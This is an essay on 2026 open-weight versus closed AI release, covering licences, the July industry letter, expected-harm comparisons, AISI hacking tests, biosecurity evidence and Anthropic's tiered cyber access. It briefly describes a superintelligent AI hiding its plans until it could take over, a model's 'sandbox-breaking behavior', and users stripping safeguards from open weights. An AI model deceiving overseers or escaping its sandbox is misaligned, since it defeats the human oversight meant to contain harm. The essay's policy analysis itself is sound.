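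### What a developer keeps

Compute remains a barrier, though a lower one than it was. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. A small firm could buy those. A business with a million customers would still need a data centre, and most would have to pay a cloud company to use one.

The developer also keeps its training data and methods, which a competitor would need to build a better model. It keeps its distribution channels too. Meta launched the first Muse Spark across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses, and a competitor that downloads the open version gets none of those users.

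Above all, the developer controls the next model. A customer who has spent a year adapting an open model can keep it forever, but it will fall further behind the frontier every month. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats openness as something like outsourcing, in which outside companies adapt a model to particular industries while the developer keeps the expensive stage that few others can copy. Foster criticizes the power this leaves with the leading companies but thinks their race for technological leadership may still spread useful knowledge to others.

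### Licences that bind competitors

A company can publish a model's weights and still restrict who may use them. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) required separate permission for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, and Meta could refuse it for any reason. Few companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta. The licence also ended for anyone who sued Meta claiming that Llama infringed their intellectual property, so a publisher that used Llama would have had to give it up to sue over its books.

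Muse Spark Open also has a custom licence. Meta describes the commercial terms as "limited" and says they let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some can't.

Meta's licence bans military use, but this did not stop Chinese army researchers from using its model, since they had little reason to fear an American lawsuit. A large American competitor would take the same licence seriously because it has assets to lose. Such terms therefore restrain Meta's rivals much better than they prevent misuse.

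Restrictive licences are not the norm, however. Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's recent models all use the Apache 2.0 licence, according to AI Central, and Z.ai published GLM-5 under the permissive MIT licence. Both licences let companies of any size use and sell the models. As long as good models are available on these terms, a developer that demands much more will lose users.

### The value of the word "open"

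Mozilla found that few of the models companies call open come with their training data. Critics call this "open washing". Foster summarises the charge as being that a company looks more ethical and more useful to society without doing what real openness would require. The label misleads people who think it means outsiders have been able to check how the company made the model.

The missing training data matters most to people who want to hold the developer to account. They can test how the model behaves, but they can't find out whether the developer trained it on pirated books or private medical records. AI Central notes that customers can't assess their copyright risk either, which is a serious problem for a bank or hospital that has to document its systems.

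The label can also have legal value. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which is roughly the power to cause large-scale harm. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, suggests that Meta's release fits this exemption. That seems doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because its licence restricts commercial use and regulators may well decide that such a capable model poses a systemic risk. Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that Meta released under Apache 2.0 in August, is a better candidate for the exemption.

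### Free models that sell something else

When people use two products together, making one cheaper raises demand for the other. If a business with $100 to spend on AI no longer has to pay a developer $60 for the model, it can spend more on chips or cloud services. A chip company can therefore profit from a model it gives away. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main goal is to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

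This isn't abusive in itself, and customers get a free model. But free models could drive out developers who have nothing else to sell, leaving customers dependent on whoever owns the chips and data centres. That hasn't happened, and open models also give customers some choice of chips. Muse Spark Open runs on hardware from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia, and Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips. Still, some of the money that closed developers lose goes to companies larger than they are, so not all of it is a loss of corporate power.

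### Opening, then closing

A company can also publish its models while it needs users and stop once it has them. Meta looked like the clearest case in April 2026. It had been the best-known publisher of open weights since 2023, but on 8 April it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, a technical paper or any account of its methods. In July it began charging for access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had sold access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

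Meta then partly reversed course.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Available in Meta's own apps |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Free in Meta's app, paid for developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Autumn | Muse Wonder | Closed | Meta keeps it proprietary |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

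Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* explains the release in commercial terms, saying that Meta had "read the room" because the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control of their models. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Bloomberg the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. That policy is in some tension with Mark Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

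Alibaba made a similar but less dramatic shift. It had built its reputation on open models, but in September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, without the weights. People could use it free in Alibaba's chat app, and developers could pay for access through its cloud. Alibaba still releases some open models. AI Central lists Qwen 3.6, from 2026, among the models available under Apache 2.0.

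Neither company has abandoned openness, and nothing shows that either planned from the start to lure users in and then close. Both now publish good models while keeping their best for themselves. Users still depend on the developer's release schedule. Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, and someone who built a product on Llama 4 in April 2025 waited about sixteen months for Meta's next open model. They could keep using Llama 4 or move to another developer's open model. AI Central argues that Meta's departure did little damage because five other major laboratories were publishing competitive models by then. The protection that open weights offer therefore depends on how many companies publish them, not on any one company's good intentions.

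### The July letter

In July 2026, many companies that benefit from open models defended them publicly, prompted by a fear that Washington would restrict Chinese ones after the release of Kimi K3. Officials had considered restrictions before. According to PPC Land's summary of Axios reporting, one plan would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials had blocked such plans because they feared harming innovation. One unnamed source said that leading AI laboratories or their allies have asked officials several times a year to ban open-source models, but the summary doesn't name the laboratories.

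On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The original signers included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Amazon had signed by 2 August. The number of signers passed 270 on 3 August, and Microsoft later closed the list.

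The signers ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying, and to address unlawful copying with targeted rules. They argue that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider and prevent a few companies from controlling a critical technology.

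The letter does not commit its signers to publish anything, which made it easy for companies that sell mostly closed models to sign. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as allied with Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI could still sign without changing its business, and its spokesperson had already said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Its signature is therefore better evidence that it opposed a ban than that it wanted frontier models to be more open.

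### What the signers gain

Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out, while Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build or host open models. Nvidia would gain from almost everything in the letter, because cheap models lead more people to run AI and government money for compute would probably buy many of its chips.

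Microsoft's position is less obvious, because it is one of OpenAI's largest backers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. Paul Roetzer, who runs the consultancy SmarterX, asked why it would champion open models when it has so much invested in a closed developer. One likely reason is that Microsoft rents out computing power and sells software built on AI, so it can earn money whichever model a customer chooses. Muse Spark Open, for instance, was available through its cloud from the first day. Good open models also make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI.

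Google also supports openness without giving up its lead. SmarterX says Google typically waits 12 to 18 months before publishing the weights of a former frontier model. A small developer can do a great deal with such a model, but it poses little threat to Google's newest one.

These interests don't make the signers' arguments wrong. A hospital that runs its own model gains control, even if Nvidia profits from the chips. But the signers warn at length about power concentrating in a few closed models and much less about chips and cloud services, where many of them make their money. They say that open weights create competition in those markets too. This may be true, but it depends on customers being able to move a model to another company's hardware, and the letter proposes no rule to guarantee that.

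### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign, and it has more to lose from open models than most. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. At that level of revenue, covering those commitments would take about twelve years of sales, so Anthropic needs to grow fast and keep its prices up. Google could lose money on its models and cover the losses with advertising revenue, but Anthropic has no comparable business.

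Anthropic also depends heavily on business customers, who watch their costs. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk that these customers would switch to cheaper models "existential". In late July, however, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that businesses were still paying premium prices for Claude.

Dario Amodei agreed with more of the letter than the public quarrel suggested. In Anthropic's statement replying to it, he accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disputed the claims about safety, including that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also wanted any test for dangerous abilities to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption would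 cover many of Anthropic's smaller competitors but not Moonshot or Meta.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Both judgements seem right. Anthropic's claims about safety need the same independent checking as Nvidia's claims about competition.

### When nobody can find the company responsible

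Openness can also help a company, usually not the one that trained the model, escape accountability. The signers of the July letter concede that modified versions of an open model are "difficult to trace or reverse". Suppose a company downloads a model, trains it to screen tenants and sells the result to landlords under a new name. If the program unfairly rejects people with disabilities, the original developer has no record of this and can't switch the program off. The rejected applicants may not even know that a landlord used a model.

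The screening company remains responsible for what it sells, because discrimination law applies whether its model is open or closed. But someone has to identify the company first, and all the evidence may be on its own machines. With a closed model, the developer might also have records that a court could demand. Those records help only if someone looks at them, and a developer has a financial reason not to investigate a harmful customer that pays it.

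Websites that "undress" people in photographs are one example of commercial abuse. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen such sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. According to the city, the sites relied on open-source image generators that people had adapted to make pornography. The city could name some of the operators but had to sue others as unknown persons. The developers who released the original image generators could not see how the sites were using them or withdraw the copies.

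Those generators were much simpler than today's frontier models, and the sites' purpose was obvious to anyone who visited them. A harmful program for screening tenants or setting insurance prices would be harder to notice. There are few well-documented cases of such abuse involving open language models, which may mean that it is rare or that victims and regulators can't trace it.

### Who gains protection

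Open weights most help businesses like Windsurf, which lost access to Claude because of who might buy it. It is much harder for any one developer to bully a business that has engineers, can pay for computing and can manage with a model several months behind the best. Even a business that never downloads an open model can bargain for better terms because it could switch to one. But a business whose product needs the newest abilities still has to buy them from one of a few closed developers.

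A company that wants to train its own frontier model gains less from open release. It can study an open model and build on it, but it still has to find the money, chips and data to train the next one. Ordinary users may pay less for products, but they rarely choose the model inside them and can't tell what the seller does with their data. WhatsApp users depend on Meta just as much as before. Openness doesn't protect the people whom a company uses an open model to judge or exploit, and they may lose the only outside party that could see what the company did.

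Open release therefore removes a good deal of a developer's power over business customers, but much less of the power companies have over everyone else. Business customers are protected only while someone keeps publishing good models. That now depends largely on Chinese developers and on American companies that make most of their money from chips, cloud services or advertising, and any of them could stop when it no longer pays.

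## Can the harms of open and closed release be ranked?

Publishing a model's weights gives businesses independence, but it also gives criminals a model that nobody can take away from them. Keeping the weights closed reverses both effects. Ranking the two requires estimating how much harm each adds to what people would suffer anyway, then weighing harms as different as a ransomware attack on a hospital and a government spying on its opponents.

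### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of open models against closed models or older technology, such as web search. They recommend assessing it in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
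3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could adapt old defences or build new ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. Hackers looking for software flaws already had free automated tools in 2024, and defenders used similar tools and paid rewards to people who reported flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated this search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models let amateurs produce pictures of a specific person on a phone, and there was no good defence. The "undress" websites that San Francisco sued later that year fit this description.

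Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One of these had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. An incomplete study leaves open whether the risk is large or small.

The paper says its low rating for hacking assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions looked safer in 2024 than they do now, so the assessment needs to be redone for each generation of models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that even a careful comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model in ways that weaken its protections.

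The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Zhang describes a test of practical biology knowledge in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. gpt-oss therefore added little risk relative to those models, but much more relative to a world with no open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that if every developer measures its release only against the previous one, each can honestly report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing. Hypothetically, ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6.

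### The same test for closed control

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer. Their six steps also work for examining gatekeepers, although the paper does not use them that way. The threat is then that a company or government abuses its control of a model, and the baseline is what that company or government could do if everyone had the weights.

Measured this way, closure is responsible for some of the abuses in earlier sections but not for others. Anthropic could cut off Windsurf only because Windsurf had no copy of Claude. For the same reason, an American order could take Fable away from a company in Berlin. Closure added nothing to Meta's power over rival assistants on WhatsApp, which came from owning the app. It adds little to a spy agency's ability to search location records bought from data brokers, since the agency could use a downloaded model a few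 months behind the best. In that case closure may even reduce the risk, because a supplier can object. Closure contributes most to an AI-enabled coup that relies on exclusive access, since the plotters would lose their advantage if their opponents had the same model.

The existing defences against gatekeepers are courts, journalists, competitors and the open models that customers can switch to. They have restrained companies such as Meta and Anthropic, but work much less well against a government in an emergency, and hardly at all in a country without independent courts.

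The marginal harm of closed release is therefore smaller than all the harm that governments and companies do with closed models, and the marginal harm of open release is likewise smaller than all the harm that criminals do with open ones. An argument that compares one side's total harm with the other side's marginal harm is biased towards the side whose marginal harm it counts.

### A worked comparison

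Ranking the harms requires estimates of how many actors could misuse a model, how likely each is to do so, and how much harm would result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that publishing a model gives it to 10,000 people capable of serious misuse, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing 1 unit of harm to society. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 10 units a year. Now suppose that keeping the model closed leaves it with five gatekeepers, each with a 2% chance per year of an abuse that causes 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 × 0.02 × 100, which is also 10 units a year.

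Changing any one input breaks the tie.

| Change to the starting case | Open | Closed | Lower harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 20,000 capable users | 20 | 10 | Closed |
| Each user's chance of misuse falls to 0.05% | 5 | 10 | Open |
| Each misuse costs 3 units | 30 | 10 | Closed |
| 10 gatekeepers | 10 | 20 | Open |
| Each gatekeeper's chance of abuse falls to 1% | 10 | 5 | Closed |
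| Each abuse costs 300 units | 10 | 30 | Open |

These changes only double, halve or triple an input, and nobody knows the real values anywhere near that precisely. The inputs also affect each other. A more capable model probably increases both the number of people who can do serious harm with it and the damage each can do. Having fewer gatekeepers seems better in the table, but each would have more power. If a single company controlled everything and still had a 2% chance of abuse, an abuse that did 500 units of harm would bring the expected harm back to 10.

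Setting the harm of a gatekeeper's abuse at 100 depends on an unstated judgement, the hardest in the comparison, about how many ransomware attacks are as bad as a rigged election. People who agree on every fact could reasonably choose 20 or 2,000.

### Averages and worst cases

Two policies with the same average harm can also be very different to live through. If the users act independently, open release causes between 4 and 17 units of harm in about 97 years out of 100. Closed control causes no harm in about 90 years out of 100 and at least 100 units in each of the others.

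If better oversight lowers each gatekeeper's chance of abuse to 1%, closed control causes an average of 5 units of harm a year while open release still causes 10, so anyone who compares averages should prefer closed control. A more cautious person might prefer the option whose worst single event does less harm. That event causes 1 unit of harm under open release and 100 under closed control, so this person should choose open release, even though it causes twice as much harm on average. People make a similar choice when they buy fire insurance, which costs more on average than it pays out.

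The cautious rule, which looks only at the worst outcome, can also favour closed control. Suppose each of the 10,000 users also has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting a pandemic that costs 10,000 units. This adds only 0.1 units to the yearly average, but the worst single event now happens under open release. Adding a tiny chance of a permanent dictatorship under closed control could reverse the ranking again. The rule's ranking therefore depends on the events that people know least about.

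Treating users as independent also makes the harm from open release look steadier than it may be. If one criminal builds an attack tool from a published model and shares it, thousands of people may use it in the same week. Gatekeepers may not be independent either, since one government can give orders to several companies at once.

### What nobody can undo

A yearly average doesn't show how long the harm lasts. In December 2026, Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The decision followed official warnings that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that people still rely on. Anthropic could add this restriction to models it had already released, but no developer can add one to copies that people have downloaded.

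Some of the danger from a published model fades as the world adapts to it. A model that is good at exploiting flaws in the software of 2026 will be less dangerous once people have fixed those flaws. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus stay useful for much longer, because people can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software.

Closed control can also do lasting harm, so irreversibility shouldn't count only against open weights. Gatekeepers' everyday abuses are usually temporary. Windsurf, for example, soon got Claude back, but a ruler who used AI to take control of the courts, army and elections might stay in power for decades. If an abuse does 100 units of harm a year and lasts 20 years, the total is 2,000 units, and the expected harm of closed control in the starting case rises from 10 to 200 units.

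The calculation also treats open and closed models as alternatives, although both exist at once. People already misuse open models while gatekeepers control better closed ones, so the world may suffer both sets of harms. Each kind also limits the harms of the other, because open models give customers an alternative if a gatekeeper mistreats them, and closed models give defenders a few months to prepare. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model needs to know how that release would change this mix. The release's benefits matter too, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh them against the risks.

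### Whom does secrecy delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a more detailed model that includes some of these complications. It starts from the premise that withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the model or use a rival's release. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably can't do any of these.

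In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute for the AI model at a constant rate λ. The chance that a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's usefulness that publication would add for the group at that point. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it therefore does more for defenders.

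This is not enough to justify publication. Opportunistic criminals have few other ways to get a powerful model, so they gain nearly its full value. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The figures show how often each policy gave the best result, not how likely it is to be right.

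| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then publication | 31.3% |
| Permanent control by the developer | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Permanent control ranked first in 2.5% of combinations when the assumed level of opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Commey's baseline assumes that closed control never causes a lasting loss, such as political capture of the developer. In the wider comparison, permanent control's share fell from 25.8% to 12.7% as that loss rose from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest. Permanent control ranked first in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges for all the inputs, and in 32.3% with wide ones. Because the results depend so much on these assumptions,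 the paper is better evidence about which quantities matter than about which policy is best.

### Hacking

In the industry letter of July 2026, Nvidia and the other signers claimed that broad access would help defenders, because they need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks, and because many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies. They also warned that intruders could breach closed models, and that relying on a few creates "single points of failure". In his reply for Anthropic, Dario Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more.

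*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that many organisations can't afford to hire people to test their defences, and that AI agents could do this for them. But it argues that these agents currently help attackers more, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Zhang cites early polling of experts that leaned towards attackers, at least in the short term. In the longer term, defenders have an advantage because one repair can protect everyone who installs it, though finding more flaws helps them only if they can also fix them faster.

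Recent tests show how quickly attackers' tools are spreading. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on a joint British and American hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December test on simulated networks.

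Martin reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos came close. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. There were too few attempts to show which model is better, but the results show that anyone can now download roughly the ability that the American government restricted in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

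The simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI says the results don't necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended one. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two newer closed models from OpenAI did. The tests support Amodei's view that open release gives attackers dangerous abilities, but they don't measure how much the same models help defenders. Hugging Face's use of an open model to defend itself is only one example of that benefit.

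How much closure helps defenders depends on how fast they use the time it gives them. Commey calculates the chance that a defender with early access is ready before attackers have a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's yearly rate of putting protections in place, λ is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the number of years before publication. If τ is half a year, close to the measured gap in hacking ability, and λ is Commey's 0.95, a bank that needs just under five months on average to put protections in place has about a 60% chance of being ready in time. A small hospital that needs two years has about an 18% chance. The hospital would also need early access to the closed model, which gatekeepers usually give to larger organisations.

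Complete closure also makes the search for flaws hard for outsiders to measure, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out. If only one company knows how many flaws its model has found, nobody else can judge whether defenders are catching up.

### Biology

Amodei's strongest example of an attacker's advantage is a pandemic. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take several years even in the best case. Giving more hospitals the same model would not make up for that delay, because someone would still have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. If models become that capable, he is probably right that broad access would favour attackers.

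The evidence that models have become that capable is mixed. They now know a great deal of biology. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little biology training were about four times as accurate on biology tests with AI help as without it.

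Laboratory work is harder to learn from a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried to complete the main steps needed to produce a virus, including growing cells and assembling DNA. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Among those who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 63% of the internet-only group. The models dated from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since.

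*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disagrees with the reassuring reading, arguing that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. The trial doesn't refute this, because a determined person with some laboratory experience may be able to use advice that a novice can't. SecureBio similarly thought GPT-5.5's cautious, general answers would do little for novices but might help experts plan.

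For now, the people most likely to gain dangerous help are probably those who have laboratory skills but lack some specialist knowledge. Few people fit this description and very few of them want to cause a pandemic, but any one who did could do enormous damage. Closed developers can at least try to refuse to help them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how often 52 models refused dangerous biology requests. The most cautious models refused almost all of them, and no open-weight model refused nearly as many. Users can also remove the safeguards from published weights.

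Amodei wants pre-release tests to determine how dangerous a model is. But tests are better at finding danger than at proving safety, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians in a speech that Zhang quotes. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 model could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before publishing it might stop them from ever publishing another frontier model, but blocking only models that have been proven dangerous would let some dangerous ones through.

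People who disagree about open release often disagree about which of these mistakes is worse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence, because restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Özcan and colleagues reply to such arguments that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Both points are fair, but the AI Frontiers article applies its standard unevenly. It requires proof of catastrophic misuse, yet treats digital feudalism, which is also a prediction, as reason enough to keep models open. It also stated in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a claim that the hacking tests of 2026 have made out of date.

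### Waiting for the first disaster

Some people who expect serious misuse still oppose acting now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that voters and governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so he thinks people worried about AI should fight for early action only where the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it could win, but not of criminal hacking. If criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he thinks governments would panic and ban them long before the internet collapsed.

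Alexander worries more about bioterrorism, but he expects small attacks first. The median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough for a ban.

He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between these two stages. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. As a rough calculation, if help with biological attacks grew at the same speed, it would go from twice to a thousand times in about three and a half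 years. The chance of no serious attempt in that time is only 3% if there is one a year on average, and about 50% if there is one every five years. AI's help with biology may well improve more slowly than its hacking, but newer models' hacking ability has already grown faster than AISI estimated.

Alexander answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get the public's attention. This is plausible, but a ban after the first disaster would only stop new releases. The model behind the disaster would remain available, along with any better ones released before the ban. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers. People would also first have to find out that the attacker had used an open model.

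The political premise is also too strong. The American government restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026 without waiting for a disaster, so officials can evidently act early, at least against a closed model that one company can switch off.

Alexander's advice makes more sense for campaigners than for governments. A small group of activists has limited influence and may be wise to save it for another cause, but a government can test models and prepare hospitals now without banning anything. His argument is reasonably persuasive about hacking, where early damage is likely to be visible and survivable, but much weaker about pandemics.

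His test, whether the first warning would come too late, also has consequences for closed control that he does not discuss. Small abuses by gatekeepers serve as warnings, and people have reacted to them. But if a few people used exclusive access to take over a government, those who wanted to respond might no longer have the courts or elections to do it with. By his test, extreme concentration of power deserves early action for much the same reason as a hostile superintelligence.

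### How far the ranking depends on trust

In the worked comparison, the 2% chance that a gatekeeper commits a serious abuse reflects a level of trust in institutions. Someone who trusts the companies, and the courts that supervise them, might put the chance at 0.5%, which lowers the expected harm of closed control to 2.5 units a year. Someone who has lived under a police state might put it at 10%, which raises the expected harm to 50 units. Both could accept every test result on hacking and biology, leave the expected harm of open release at 10 units, and still disagree about which is worse.

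Open release also requires people to trust software companies to fix flaws, hospitals to install the fixes and health agencies to notice outbreaks early. A person who thinks all of these work well should expect less damage from each misuse. Someone who distrusts every institution can't easily rank the two, because a government too weak to restrain a company may also be too weak to stop an epidemic.

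The record of 2026 is of only limited use for estimating these risks. The rulings on the government's retaliation against Anthropic and on Meta's WhatsApp terms make some abuse by gatekeepers look likely, but neither case came close to a permanent seizure of power. It isn't clear how to estimate the chance of a very large abuse from a handful of smaller ones. The same problem applies to open models, since crime with them is common but nobody has used one to cause a catastrophe.

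New evidence could still change a reasonable person's ranking. The case for closure would be stronger if an open model broke into well-defended networks, or if people with some laboratory training produced viruses much more often with a current model than without one. It would be weaker if software companies consistently fixed flaws faster than criminals exploited them after each new open release. Proof that spies had stolen the weights of the best closed models would also weaken it, because closure would then be restricting ordinary defenders and small criminals while the most dangerous states had the models anyway. So would proof that a democratic government had secretly used a closed model against its opponents, while years of independent inspections that found no such abuse would strengthen it.

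Researchers can download an open model on the day it appears and publish what it can do. Evidence about gatekeepers is much harder to find because it is mostly in classified contracts, private company records and secret government orders. People who rank the harms only by what researchers have documented will probably underestimate the dangers of closed control.

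## Is the choice forced, or are there workable arrangements in between?

Developers already offer arrangements between open and closed release, such as vetted access and delayed publication. People who say the choice is forced often confuse the claim that no such arrangements exist with the claim that every one of them carries one of the two harms, which is harder to dismiss. If strangers have a copy of the weights at a given moment, nobody can take the model away from criminals or secret police. Otherwise, somebody is holding it back and can misuse that position.

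Even if the second claim is true, it leaves open how much harm remains. A gatekeeper whom a court can overrule within a week is less dangerous than one who answers to nobody, and weights in thirty guarded laboratories are less dangerous than weights on a public website. Four questions help to compare the arrangements:

1. Who decides on access?
2. Who can copy the weights?
3. Who can withdraw access?
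4. What restrains the decider?

The developer of an ordinary closed model decides who can use it and can end a customer's access, within the limits set by law, competition and its reputation. Only its own staff can copy the weights. Once a developer has published the weights, it has made the decision about access for everyone, since anyone can copy them and nobody can withdraw them. A middle course has to improve at least one of three things: who decides on access, who can copy the weights, and whether access can be withdrawn.

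### Trusted access

Trusted access keeps the weights with the developer but lets approved users do things that the public can't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers under two sets of rules. Anyone may use Fable, whose filters stop high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an older model answers the blocked requests. Organisations that want fewer filters have to apply for Mythos.

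Anthropic checks users because it often can't tell a good request from a bad one. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the same skill helps a security team find and fix a flaw and helps a criminal exploit it. Since October 2026, the company has sorted approved security users into three tiers, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
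|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

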